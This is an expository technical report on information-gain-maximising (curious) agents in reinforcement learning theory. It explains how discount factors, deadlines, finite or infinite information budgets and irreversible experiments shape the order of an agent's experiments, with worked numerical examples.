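# How discounting and horizon length change when a curious agent runs its experiments

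## What a curious agent maximises, and what discounting and horizons are

An information-gain maximiser, or knowledge-seeking agent, is a mathematical model of an agent whose only goal is to find out which world it is in. It collects no reward. The model comes from the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn to act in unknown surroundings by trial and error. Most of these agents must divide their time between exploring and using what they already know. A knowledge-seeking agent only explores, so researchers can use it to study exploration by itself.

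A discount factor makes information that arrives later count for less, and a planning horizon limits how far ahead a curious agent looks. Both affect the order of its experiments and when, if ever, it runs one it cannot undo. One worry is that, because a world holds only a limited amount of information, an agent that maximises nothing else will rush to extract it through early, aggressive and irreversible experiments.

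Whether it does so depends partly on what "front-loaded" means. Suppose an agent can only toss a coin of unknown bias, and at the start it considers every bias equally likely. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, point out that the total it can expect to learn grows only logarithmically with the number of tosses. On average, the first toss yields 0.28 bits of information about the bias and the tenth yields 0.06 (own calculation), where one bit is the information that settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The agent learns more from the early tosses, but it has not hurried, because it could not have chosen a different order.

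Front-loading here means choosing to run an experiment earlier than an undiscounted agent with unlimited time would need to. A learning curve that rises steeply and then flattens is not evidence of front-loading, because diminishing returns produce the same curve.

### Where the idea came from

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces knowledge seeking back to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995. Two fuller formulations appeared in 2011. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) criticised AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, for needing a "teacher" to supply its rewards. Orseau proposed an agent that needs no teacher and aims to explore its world completely.

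Sun and colleagues asked how an agent in an unknown environment should choose its actions to accumulate knowledge as quickly as possible. They use a "curiosity value", which is the information the agent expects to gain from a given number of further actions. For an agent with a fixed life span, they prove that the optimal policy is the one with the largest expected total information gain by the end. This goal differs slightly from learning as quickly as possible, because a policy can reach the largest total without being ahead of other policies at every point.

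*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) then defined an agent for worlds that contain chance. The agent maximises information gain, which is defined exactly below.

### Worlds, beliefs and the mixture

At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors deliver from its environment. The history is the list of actions and percepts so far. An environment, or world, is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action after any history.

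Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, makes few of the usual simplifying assumptions. The next percept may depend on the whole past, the agent may observe only part of its environment, and some mistakes may be permanent.

The agent does not know which world it faces, but it has a list of candidates. The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The theory assumes that the true world is on the list. Leike regards this as a weak assumption when the list is large enough, for example when it contains every world that a computer could simulate.

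Before the first step the agent gives each candidate world ν a degree of belief w(ν), all of them adding up to 1. This is the prior. The agent's overall prediction for a percept e is the average of what the candidates predict, weighted by belief:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

This average is the mixture. When a percept arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

w(ν | e) = w(ν) · ν(e) / ξ(e)

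The agent's belief in a world rises if that world assigned the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and falls if it assigned a lower one. If the world assigned the percept zero probability, belief in it drops to zero. A single wrong prediction therefore eliminates a deterministic world, where every action has one certain result, while an unlikely percept only lowers belief in a stochastic world.

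*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) distinguishes two reasons why the mixture's prediction of a percept can be uncertain. The agent may not know which world it is in, or the worlds themselves may be noisy. Experiments can remove only the first kind of uncertainty.

### Information gain

Entropy measures how spread out the agent's beliefs are:

Ent(w) = −Σ w(ν) · log₂ w(ν)

The entropy of the agent's beliefs is zero when the agent is certain and one bit when two worlds are equally likely. The information gain from a percept is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior.

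In a small example (own calculation), a machine has a button and a lamp. In world A the lamp always shows red, while in world B it shows red or green with equal probability. The agent assigns each world a probability of one half, so it starts with one bit of entropy. It presses the button once.

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the mixture | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Belief in world A afterwards | 0.667 | 0 |
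| Entropy afterwards, in bits | 0.918 | 0 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.082 | 1 |

Seeing green removes the agent's uncertainty, while seeing red reduces it only slightly. Weighted by their probabilities, the two gains average 0.311 bits, which is the information the agent can expect to gain by pressing the button.

There is a second route to the same number. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of predictions lies from another. For a world ν and the mixture ξ it is

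KL(ν ‖ ξ) = Σ ν(e) · log₂( ν(e) / ξ(e) )

For world A, the divergence is log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. For world B, it is half of log₂(0.5/0.75) plus half of log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.208 bits. The agent assigns each world a probability of one half, so the average divergence is again 0.311 bits.

The agreement is general. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of these agents, derives it line by line. The expected gain is a sum over percepts, each weighted by ξ(e). Bayes' rule lets one replace ξ(e) · w(ν | e) with w(ν) · ν(e), so that each world's own probabilities now do the weighting. What remains inside the logarithm is the ratio of posterior to prior belief, and by Bayes' rule that ratio equals ν(e)/ξ(e). The result is

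expected information gain = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

The KL form shows that an experiment is valuable to the extent that the candidate worlds predict different probabilities for its outcome. If all the worlds the agent still considers possible give the same probabilities, each one matches the mixture, every divergence is zero and the agent learns nothing from the experiment.

Sun and colleagues instead define the gain from a single percept as the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. The two definitions can give different values for the same outcome. Suppose the agent's belief in world A starts at 0.2 and rises to one third when it sees red. The agent is now less certain, so the gain is −0.20 bits under the entropy definition, but the KL divergence is +0.07 bits. Averaged over red and green, both definitions give 0.171 bits (own calculation). Since the agent plans using averages, it makes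 the same choices under either definition.

Their paper also shows that information gain is additive in expectation, so the expected gain from two stages of experiments equals the expected gain from the first stage plus that from the second. This lets the agent plan ahead much as a reward-seeker would. The value of an action is its immediate expected gain plus the expected curiosity value of the situation it leads to. Because of the second term, an agent can turn down a good experiment now to keep a better one available later.

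An older version of the agent, which Orseau introduced in 2011, seeks entropy in its percepts instead. It scores each percept by how improbable the mixture made it. In a noisy world, percepts can stay improbable forever without giving the agent any information about which world it is in. An entropy-seeking agent would therefore watch television static indefinitely, even though the expected information gain from watching is zero once the candidate worlds all assign the static the same probabilities.

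### Discount functions and horizons

Nothing so far distinguishes a bit learned now from a bit learned in a million steps. The discount function does that. In Leike's definition it gives each time step t a weight γ(t), which is never negative, and the weights over all time have a finite sum. A curious agent multiplies the information that it gains at each step by that step's weight, and maximises the expected total. The remaining weight at step t is the sum from there on:

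Γ(t) = γ(t) + γ(t+1) + γ(t+2) + …

Leike attaches each weight to a fixed time step rather than to a distance from the present. Whatever happens at step 500 has weight γ(500), whether the agent considers it at step 1 or at step 499. This makes the agent time consistent, meaning that the passage of time alone gives it no reason to abandon a plan.

The effective horizon at step t is the smallest number of steps k after which at most a chosen small share ε of the remaining weight is left, that is, Γ(t+k)/Γ(t) ≤ ε.

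Geometric discounting is the most common choice. With a factor of 0.9, the weights are 0.9, 0.9², 0.9³ and so on, and the weight remaining after k steps is 0.9ᵏ of the original total. The effective horizon that covers all but 10% of the weight is the first k at which 0.9ᵏ is 0.1 or less. This is 22 steps, since 0.9²¹ is about 0.109 and 0.9²² about 0.098. The horizon is the same at every age t because the fraction left after k steps does not depend on t. A factor of 0.99 lengthens it to 230 steps (own calculation).

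Sun and colleagues interpret the discount factor more concretely, as the agent's chance of remaining in the environment at each step. The agent is then impatient only because it may have to leave for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chance of leaving is 10% per step, and the agent completes ten actions on average (own calculation).

The effective horizon measures how heavily the agent weights future information, but the agent still values information beyond it. With a discount factor of 0.9, one bit gained 30 steps later is worth about 0.04 bits now (own calculation), which is more than a nearly useless experiment would yield immediately.

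A fixed horizon gives equal weight to every step up to some last step and no weight to later ones. The effective horizon shrinks as the last step approaches. With a last step of 100 and the same 10% share, it is 90 steps at the beginning, 45 at step 51 and 9 at step 91. Within the horizon, the agent has no preference for early information as such, because the successive falls in entropy add up to the difference between the first entropy and the last. Only the agent's remaining uncertainty at the end matters.

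An agent can also use a discount whose effective horizon grows as the agent ages, or a planning window that it shifts forward at every step. Some such limit is often mathematically necessary. If the prior has infinite entropy, the expected total can be infinite without a deadline or a discount, as it is for the coin.

### Traps

A trap is a state, or a set of states, that the agent cannot leave and where it can gain little or nothing more. Aslanides describes a reward-seeker's trap as one where reward is very low. A knowledge-seeker is trapped when it has little or nothing left to learn there.

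Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that there are no traps. Leike describes two common assumptions for worlds made up of states. In an ergodic world, every policy gets from any state to any other in a finite expected time, so even a careless agent recovers. In a weakly communicating world, for each pair of states, some policy gets from one to the other in a finite expected time. Neither assumption has to hold in a general environment, and an agent that does not know its world may not know which actions lead into a trap.

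An irreversible experiment is an action that yields information but permanently removes access to other information. A chemist who dissolves the only sample of a mineral learns its composition and can never study its crystal structure, but can still run other experiments in the laboratory. The extreme case is a trap, such as a one-way door into an empty room, where the agent finds out what lies behind the door and then learns nothing more.

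Orseau and colleagues report that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Further experiments have zero curiosity value inside a complete trap, so the agent weighs what the fatal action would teach against everything it could still learn elsewhere. How much it loses by entering the trap therefore depends on how much of the future it counts. On the last step before a fixed horizon, it counts no later steps, so it loses nothing by entering the trap.

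## How much information there is to collect

How much a curious agent loses in a trap depends on how much it could still have learned outside. The agent's prior sets an upper limit on that amount, and for some priors the limit is infinite. The limit follows from how information gains add up over successive experiments.

### Why expected gains add up

Suppose the agent runs two experiments. Its beliefs are w₀ at the start, w₁ after the first experiment and w₂ after the second. By the KL measure that Sun and colleagues use, its total gain is

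G(w₂ ‖ w₀) = Σ w₂(ν) · log( w₂(ν) / w₀(ν) )

Multiplying and dividing by w₁(ν) inside the logarithm splits the sum in two:

G(w₂ ‖ w₀) = G(w₂ ‖ w₁) + Σ w₂(ν) · log( w₁(ν) / w₀(ν) )

The term G(w₂ ‖ w₁) is the gain from the second experiment. The remaining sum would be the gain from the first experiment if it had w₁(ν) in front of the logarithm instead of w₂(ν). On average it does, because the agent cannot expect its belief in a world to move in any particular direction. By Bayes' rule, the possible posteriors average to the current belief when the mixture's probabilities weight them. Summing over all percepts e,

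Σ ξ(e) · w₁(ν | e) = Σ w₁(ν) · ν(e) = w₁(ν)

In the lamp example, the belief in world A becomes 0.667 with probability 0.75 and zero with probability 0.25, which averages to the original 0.5. Putting w₁ in place of w₂ gives the result, where E is the average over the outcomes of the second experiment:

E[ G(w₂ ‖ w₀) ] = G(w₁ ‖ w₀) + E[ G(w₂ ‖ w₁) ]

The same step works for any number of experiments. Sun and colleagues point out that other measures of learning do not necessarily split this way.

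The gains that the agent realises from successive observations may not sum to its total gain. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time in world A and 20% of the time in world B, and the agent considers the two worlds equally likely. If the first toss is heads, its belief in A rises to 0.8, a gain of 0.278 bits. If the next toss is tails, the belief returns to 0.5, a gain of another 0.322 bits. The two gains sum to 0.600 bits, but the total gain is zero because the agent has returned to its original beliefs (own calculation).

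Sun and colleagues found the same effect in a longer simulation. They drew 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The learner began with a prior centred on equal probabilities, about as firm as if it had already seen 50 evenly spread samples. The sum of the one-step gains rose steadily, but the total gain relative to the prior fluctuated because some samples moved the learner's beliefs back towards the prior. The two measures could differ widely. An agent can therefore treat information gain as an ordinary reward only when planning ahead, because adding up its past gains would overestimate how much it had learned.

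By contrast, the falls in entropy at each step add up exactly to the total fall along every history, though entropy can rise at a single step. In the two-toss example, it falls by 0.278 bits and then rises by the same amount.

### The entropy of the prior as a limit

Averaging the falls in entropy over all possible histories gives

expected total gain = Ent(prior) − E[ Ent(final beliefs) ]

Entropy is never negative, so the expected total cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. This limit is the agent's information budget.

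The agent may be unable to collect all of the information. Suppose there are two rooms, each of which would settle a different yes-or-no question, and entering either room permanently locks the other. The prior has 2 bits of entropy, but the agent can collect only one of them. An irreversible experiment doesn't change this total, but it makes part of it impossible to collect.

When every experiment stays available, a finite budget gives the agent no reason to hurry. Consider eight equally likely deterministic worlds, numbered from 000 to 111 in binary. The prior entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The agent has three switches, one for each digit of the world's number, and each switch lights a lamp if its digit is 1. Every switch rules out half of the remaining worlds and yields one bit, so the agent can use the switches in any order and will know its world after the third.

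The agent also has eight keys, each of which opens a box in only one of the eight worlds. Trying the keys one at a time is slower. The table gives the expected gains in bits, counting zero for any step after the agent has identified its world (own calculation).

| Experiment | Gain from switches | Total from switches | Gain from keys | Total from keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
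| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.518 | 1.061 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.488 | 1.549 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.451 | 2.000 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.406 | 2.406 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.344 | 2.750 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.250 | 3.000 |

Both methods yield 3 bits in total. An undiscounted agent with at least seven steps is indifferent between them, and with ten steps it could do nothing for the first three and still collect all 3 bits. With only three steps, it must use the switches to collect them all. The information available is the same in each case, so the urgency comes from the deadline.

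### The limit for a single world

The entropy of the prior is an average over all the worlds that the agent considers possible. There is also a limit for each world separately. Suppose that μ is the true world. The mixture includes μ with weight w(μ), and none of its other terms can be negative. For any series of percepts, it follows that

ξ ≥ w(μ) · μ

Leike calls this property dominance. It means the ratio μ/ξ never exceeds 1/w(μ), however long the agent lives and whatever it does. The KL divergence of the true world from the mixture over the agent's whole life is therefore at most −log w(μ).

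By Bayes' rule, the ratio μ/ξ is the factor by which the agent's belief in the true world has grown. That belief cannot exceed 1, so if it starts at one eighth, it can grow at most eightfold, which corresponds to 3 bits.

The two limits differ when the prior is uneven. If the agent assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two worlds, the limit is 0.152 bits if the likely world is true and 3.32 bits if the unlikely one is. The average of these, weighted by the agent's beliefs, is 0.469 bits, the entropy of the prior (own calculation). The agent has to plan with the average because it does not know which world is true.

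The limit for a single world is finite whenever the prior gives that world any weight. In proofs about the long run, it can therefore cap the number of times an agent explores, even if the prior's entropy is infinite.

### Priors with infinite entropy

An average of finite numbers can be infinite if the large ones are common enough. Suppose the prior gives group k of the candidate worlds a total weight of 2⁻ᵏ, shared equally among 2^(2ᵏ) worlds. The limit for each world in group k is then 2ᵏ + k bits, so the group adds 2⁻ᵏ(2ᵏ + k) bits to the entropy, which is more than one bit. There are infinitely many groups, so the entropy is infinite, although every world's limit is finite (own calculation).

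The best-known prior in this field has the same property. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, apply the idea to worlds and give each one the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of the world, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The limit for a single world is simply K(ν) bits, so a world with a 1,000-bit program has a limit of 1,000 bits.

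The following argument shows that the entropy of this prior is infinite (own calculation):

- For every length n there are 2ⁿ worlds that display one particular string of n binary digits and then stay blank forever.
- A program for such a world has to contain the string, a note of its length, which takes about 2·log₂ n bits, and a fixed number c of bits of instructions. The weight of the world is therefore at least 2⁻ᶜ · 2⁻ⁿ / n².
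- Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹ programs are shorter than n − 1 bits, so more than half of these worlds have a complexity of n − 1 or more.
- Each world contributes its weight times its complexity to the entropy. The worlds of length n together contribute at least a constant times (n − 1)/n², which is close to 1/n when n is large.

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and the entropy grows with it. *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) proves that the Shannon entropy also diverges for a distribution over strings defined by programs with limited running time.

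A small change to the prior makes its entropy finite. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use weights proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)), where ε is any number above zero. The extra factor 2^(−εK) shrinks exponentially as K grows, so K · 2^(−εK) never exceeds 0.54/ε. Since the original weights 2^(−K) sum to at most 1, the entropy is finite (own calculation). The change also raises the limit modestly for complex worlds. With ε at 0.1, the limit for the world with the 1,000-bit program rises from 1,000 bits to at most 1,100.

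Cohen and colleagues need the finite entropy for a proof about a reward-seeking agent that explores more often when it expects to learn more. Because the agent has only a finite amount to learn, the information it expects to gain from further exploration falls to zero, and it becomes less likely to explore.

### A coin of unknown bias

The coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start, also holds an unlimited amount of information. The information the agent expects to gain from a toss is the entropy of its prediction minus the entropy that would remain if it already knew the bias. Before the first toss, it predicts heads with probability one half, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The entropy that would remain if it knew the bias is 0.5 nats, averaged over all possible biases. The agent therefore expects to learn 0.193 nats from the first toss.

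After one toss, the agent expects the same side again with probability two thirds. The entropy of this prediction is 0.637 nats, so the second toss is expected to provide 0.137 nats of information. The table shows how the expected total information grows with the number of tosses (own calculation).

| Tosses | Expected total gain, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.330 |
| 10 | 0.854 |
| 100 | 1.900 |
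| 1,000 | 3.037 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.489 |

In the long run, every tenfold increase in the number of tosses adds about 1.15 nats of information, which is half the natural logarithm of ten. The factor is one half because after n tosses the agent knows the bias to within a range proportional to 1/√n, and the logarithm of √n is half the logarithm of n.

The total information has no upper limit because the bias can take infinitely many values, and the agent can always learn it to one more decimal place. If the bias had to be a whole percentage from 0 to 100, there would be 101 candidate worlds, and the total would be at most the natural logarithm of 101, or about 4.6 nats.

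Sun and colleagues prove a general bound on how fast such gains decline. It applies to an experiment with S possible outcomes whose probabilities are unknown. The agent describes its beliefs with a count for each outcome, starting from the counts in its prior and adding one whenever that outcome occurs. This is a Dirichlet distribution. If the counts n₁, n₂ and so on sum to n, the expected gain from the next observation is

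g = (1/n) · [ Σ f(nₛ) − f(n) ]

The function f rises steadily from 0 towards ½ and never reaches it. Since no single count exceeds the total n, the term for one outcome is no larger than f(n), and subtracting f(n) removes it or more. Each of the remaining S − 1 terms is below ½. The gain is therefore less than

(S − 1) / (2n)

For the coin, S is 2 and the prior contributes one count for each side, so n is 2 before the first toss. The bound is 0.25 nats for the first toss, against a true value of 0.193, and 0.167 for the second, against 0.137. By the tenth toss the bound is close to the true value, at 0.045 against 0.042 (own calculation).

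The bound holds for every possible sequence of observations. It limits the value of each further observation but not the total, because a sum of terms proportional to 1/n grows without limit. Sun and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to 1/n when there are three or more outcomes. The agent can keep learning from one experiment forever, but more and more slowly.

They also show that when an experiment can be repeated under the same conditions, a later observation is worth no more on average than the first. A particular result can still make the next observation more valuable. The earlier coin, for example, lands heads 80% of the time in world A and 20% in world B. If the agent's belief in A is 0.9, the first toss is worth 0.10 bits. If it lands tails, the agent becomes less sure of A, and the next toss is worth 0.24 bits (own calculation).

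### When an optimal policy exists

An agent can only maximise its expected information if some policy achieves the maximum. A fixed horizon guarantees this when there are finitely many actions and percepts, because the agent then has a finite number of plans to compare. It can find the best one by working backwards from the last step, as Sun and colleagues do, but this soon becomes impractical as the horizon grows. With two actions and two possible percepts, each step has four possible outcomes, so 20 steps have about 1.1 trillion possible sequences (own calculation).

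According to Leike, the expected total stays finite over an infinite horizon if the agent discounts the future or uses a prior with finite entropy, a condition he takes from Lattimore's *Theory of general reinforcement learning*. A finite-entropy prior does not keep the entropy-seeking agent's total finite, because noise alone can make it grow forever.

Even when the total information is finite, there may be no best policy for an undiscounted agent. Suppose two worlds are equally likely and the agent has a single test to tell them apart, after which it observes nothing more. If it runs the test at once, the result is wrong 10% of the time, and each step it waits halves the error rate. The expected gain is 0.531 bits at step 1, 0.714 at step 2 and 0.831 at step 3, and keeps rising towards one bit. Waiting one more step always increases the expected gain, so no step is the best time to run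 the test, and an agent that waits forever learns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best time is step 3 (own calculation).

Discounting limits how much information the distant future can contribute. A percept with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. If N is fixed, the discounted total cannot exceed log₂ N times the sum of the discount weights, even when the prior has infinite entropy. Steps far ahead then matter so little that the agent cannot gain by delaying forever, and some policy achieves the maximum.

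Sun and colleagues prove this in detail for worlds with a finite number of states, where the agent learns the probability of moving from each state to another. They also bound how much value an agent loses by planning only a limited number of steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 100-step plan falls short of the full discounted value by at most 0.03% of the largest gain available from a single step at the start (own calculation from their bound).

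If the number of possible percepts keeps growing, discounting can fail to keep the total expected information gain finite. Sun and colleagues give an example with an infinite list of bandits, which are slot machines with unknown odds. Bandit n has n possible outcomes, and under the agent's prior the first pull yields about log n nats. At time t the agent can use only the first e^(e^(t²)) bandits. This number is always finite, but the available bandit with the most outcomes offers a gain of roughly e^(t²) nats.

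The largest bandit is worth about 1.8 nats at step 1, 54 at step 2 and 8,100 at step 3 (own calculation). Geometric discounting multiplies the gain at each step by another factor of γ, but for any γ above zero this is too weak to offset growth of e^(t²), so the discounted total is infinite. The total is also infinite if the agent does nothing for a million steps before it starts pulling the largest bandit available, so the agent has no basis for preferring one plan to the other. Sun and colleagues conclude that curiosity values are only meaningful if the total information in the environment, or the speed at which it grows, is bounded.

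## How discounting and deadlines order experiments that can be repeated

Suppose no experiment prevents the agent from running another, so it can postpone or repeat any of them. A discount factor or a deadline can then change the order of its experiments and how many it completes, but the agent cannot destroy information by choosing badly.

### Discounting as a chance of interruption

Discounting is exactly equivalent to the random departure that Sun and colleagues use to interpret it. Let g(t) be the information that the agent expects to gain at step t under some policy. Expected gains add up, so over its first n steps the agent expects to learn

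G(n) = g(1) + g(2) + … + g(n)

Suppose the agent always completes its first step and then has to leave with probability 1 − γ after each step. It completes exactly n steps with probability (1 − γ) · γ^(n−1). By the time it leaves, it therefore expects to have learned

Σ (1 − γ) · γ^(n−1) · G(n)

where the sum runs over every possible n. The gain g(t) is part of G(t) and of every later total. Collecting all the terms that contain g(t) gives g(t) times the probability that the agent completes at least t steps, which is γ^(t−1). The sum becomes

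g(1) + γ · g(2) + γ² · g(3) + …

This is the discounted information gain, scaled so that the first step has a weight of 1. The scaling does not affect the agent's choices. Sun and colleagues state the same identity for an agent with a limited number of actions left. They write its discounted curiosity value as a weighted average of undiscounted values for different life spans, with exponentially less weight on longer spans.

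An immortal agent that discounts by 10% per step makes the same choices as an undiscounted agent whose learning has a 10% chance of ending after every step. This holds only if the agent's actions don't affect that chance, so it fails if some experiments are more likely than others to end the agent's learning.

An agent with a deadline knows which total G(n) will count, so it can plan for that total alone. A discounting agent, by contrast, needs a single policy that does well on average over all the times it might have to leave. With a discount factor of 0.9, it has a 34% chance of completing at most four steps and a 31% chance of completing at least twelve (own calculation).

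### Why order does not matter without discounting

Consider an undiscounted agent with a finite list of experiments and enough time to run them all. In each candidate world, the probabilities of the results do not depend on the order of the experiments. By Bayes' rule, the agent's final belief in a world is proportional to its prior belief multiplied by the probability of each result in that world. The product is the same in any order, so every order leads to the same final beliefs and the same expected total gain.

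As with the three switches earlier, a finite information budget alone gives the agent no reason to hurry.

Even very weak discounting breaks this tie. A bit gained at step t has a weight of γ^(t−1), which is close to 1 − (1 − γ)(t − 1) when γ is just below 1. The loss from discounting is then nearly proportional to the delay, so the agent prefers the order with the smallest total waiting time, which is the sum of each gain times the step at which it arrives (own calculation).

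### A near site and a far site

In this example, the two rules order the same experiments very differently. An agent stands at a near site, where each of the first three steps of work yields 1 bit and later steps yield nothing. A far site is four steps' walk away, and a single step of work there yields 6 bits. Walking yields no information, and the agent can walk back. The information budget is 9 bits. All figures in this example are this report's own calculations.

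With a deadline and no discounting, the best plans are these:

| Deadline, in steps | Best plan | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Work at the near site throughout | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | Finish the near site | 3 |
| 5 | Walk straight to the far site | 6 |
| 6 | Take 1 near bit, then go to the far site | 7 |
| 7 | Take 2 near bits, then go to the far site | 8 |
| 8 to 11 | Finish the near site, then go to the far site | 9 |
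| 12 or more | Either site first | 9 |

As the deadline lengthens, the agent's first choice switches back and forth. With four steps it starts at the near site, with five it leaves for the far site at once, and with six it starts at the near site again. If the near work were a single three-step task that yielded nothing until the end, the agent would go straight to the far site with any deadline from five to seven steps. With eight or more steps it can collect everything, and with twelve or more it also has time to visit the far site first and walk back.

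Now suppose that the agent has no deadline and a discount factor of 0.9. Finishing the near site first is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 6 · 0.9⁷ = 5.58 bits

Visiting the far site first and then returning is worth

6 · 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁹ + 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹¹ = 4.99 bits

The agent works at the near site first for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The trip takes nine steps, four each way and one of work, so taking a near bit before the trip instead of after it brings that bit forward by nine steps. It also delays the 6 bits by one step. If the agent discounts only slightly, the gain is nine bit-steps and the loss is six. Heavier discounting favours the near bits even more.

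The order can change if the far site offers more information. With 12 bits there, the agent visits the far site first when its discount factor is above about 0.74 and the near site first when it is below. The more patient the agent is, the more weight it gives to the size of the distant gain over how quickly it can get information.

Agents with the same average time available can run their experiments in different orders. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 completes five steps on average and starts at the near site, because that plan is worth 3.70 bits, compared with 2.79 for going to the far site first. An agent with a fixed deadline of five steps goes to the far site first. It can ignore the near site because it knows it will reach the far one, while the discounting agent may have to stop after one or two steps.

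An agent can run a distant experiment sooner when the near site runs out of information. If the near site yielded 1 bit per step forever, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would never leave. Staying would be worth 10 bits after discounting, while making the trip at once and then returning would be worth 7.8. If the near site holds only 3 bits, the agent sets off at step 4. By then the near site is exhausted, so the agent gives up nothing by running the distant experiment.

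Sun and colleagues show that discounting doesn't make their agent postpone any experiment forever. In their finite-state worlds, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often with probability 1, as long as an agent acting at random could get from any state to any other. At each step, it plans as if its current estimates of where each action leads and its expected gains were fixed, takes one action and updates them.

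The proof relies on diminishing returns. If the agent stopped trying some action, the expected gain from that action would stay the same while the gains from the actions it kept repeating fell towards zero, so the neglected action would eventually look better. The values in this simplified plan also provably approach the exact curiosity values in relative terms, so the agent eventually loses little by ignoring how its own learning will change its estimates.

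### When looking one step ahead is enough

A greedy agent runs whichever experiment has the largest expected gain at the next step, ignoring its discount factor and deadline. Where greedy choice is close to optimal, an agent that plans ahead can therefore gain little by ordering its experiments to suit its discount factor or deadline.

Greedy choice works best when every experiment is always available. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a set of possibly biased coins. The agent can toss any coin at any time, and the probability of heads depends only on the coin it chooses, so its actions have no delayed consequences. They contrast this with a dialogue, where earlier messages affect which replies are likely later.

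Walking to the far site also has a delayed consequence, because the agent learns nothing in the first four steps, which only make the fifth one valuable. A greedy agent with a five-step deadline would collect the 3 near bits and miss the 6 far ones, because it would have to look five steps ahead to see any benefit in the trip.

Greedy choice also needs diminishing returns, because otherwise an experiment that looks poor now may become valuable after another one. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, define a form of diminishing returns for agents that choose each experiment in the light of earlier results. Let ψ be a record of the experiments so far and their results, and let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected benefit of running experiment e next. The benefit is adaptive submodular if

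Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

for every record ψ′ that continues ψ and does not yet include e. The condition must hold for every possible record, so a falling average is not enough.

If this condition holds and no experiment has a negative expected benefit, the first k greedy choices achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best k-step policy achieves. If the greedy agent takes ℓ steps and the best policy takes k, the guaranteed share is 1 − e^(−ℓ/k). A greedy agent that takes twice as many steps as the best policy therefore achieves at least 86% of what that policy does.

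The greedy agent also achieves at least 63% of the best discounted total, whatever its discount factor (own calculation). This is because the discounted total is an average over random stopping times, and the greedy policy is the same for every deadline and meets the 63% guarantee at each one.

Golovin and Krause also add up the benefit still missing at each step until none is missing, and prove that the greedy policy's sum is at most four times the smallest possible. This sum equals the total waiting time that a very patient discounting agent minimises. In the earlier example with three switches and eight keys, the sum is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bit-steps for the switches and about 10.7 for the keys (own calculation).

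### Does information gain have diminishing returns?

These guarantees do not automatically apply to information gain, but there is a firmer guarantee for an agent that has to choose all its experiments in advance. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that information gain has diminishing returns over sets of observations under certain independence conditions. One sufficient condition is that the observations are independent of one another once the unknown quantity is known. *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (2020) points out that this holds even if the noise is not normally distributed. When returns diminish in this way, choosing the set greedily gives at least 63% of the information in the best set of the same size.

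The property can fail when the agent sees each result before making its next choice. For example, with the earlier coin that favours heads in one world and tails in the other, an unexpected tails made the next toss more valuable, which violates adaptive submodularity.

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) reports the same limitation for an algorithm that learns people's preferences by asking them to rank items. The algorithm has a constant-factor guarantee if it chooses all its questions beforehand, but not if it chooses them as the answers arrive. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) proposes a measure of how close a problem is to satisfying adaptive submodularity, and derives weaker guarantees from it.

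Greedy choice may still perform well when this guarantee fails. If tests have yes-or-no answers and no noise, the greedy information-seeker picks the test that splits its current beliefs most evenly, a method called generalized binary search. The total probability of the worlds the agent has ruled out is adaptive submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies to that probability, though not to the number of bits.

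There are also bounds on how many tests the agent needs. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, cite a result for generalized binary search with a modified prior. Its expected number of tests is at most that of the best policy times a factor proportional to log n, where n is the number of candidate worlds. Golovin and Krause originally claimed a logarithmic factor for a broader class of problems, but Nan and Saligrama found an error in the proof in 2017. The corrected bound has the square of the logarithm, and it is not known whether the original bound is true.

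*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that choosing noisy tests greedily gains near-maximal information in some problems, even when the noise is persistent, meaning that repeating a test reproduces the same error. The guarantee depends on how well the noisy results still separate the possibilities. If they separate them too weakly, the greedy policy can fail to select informative tests.

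### Experiments that are informative only together

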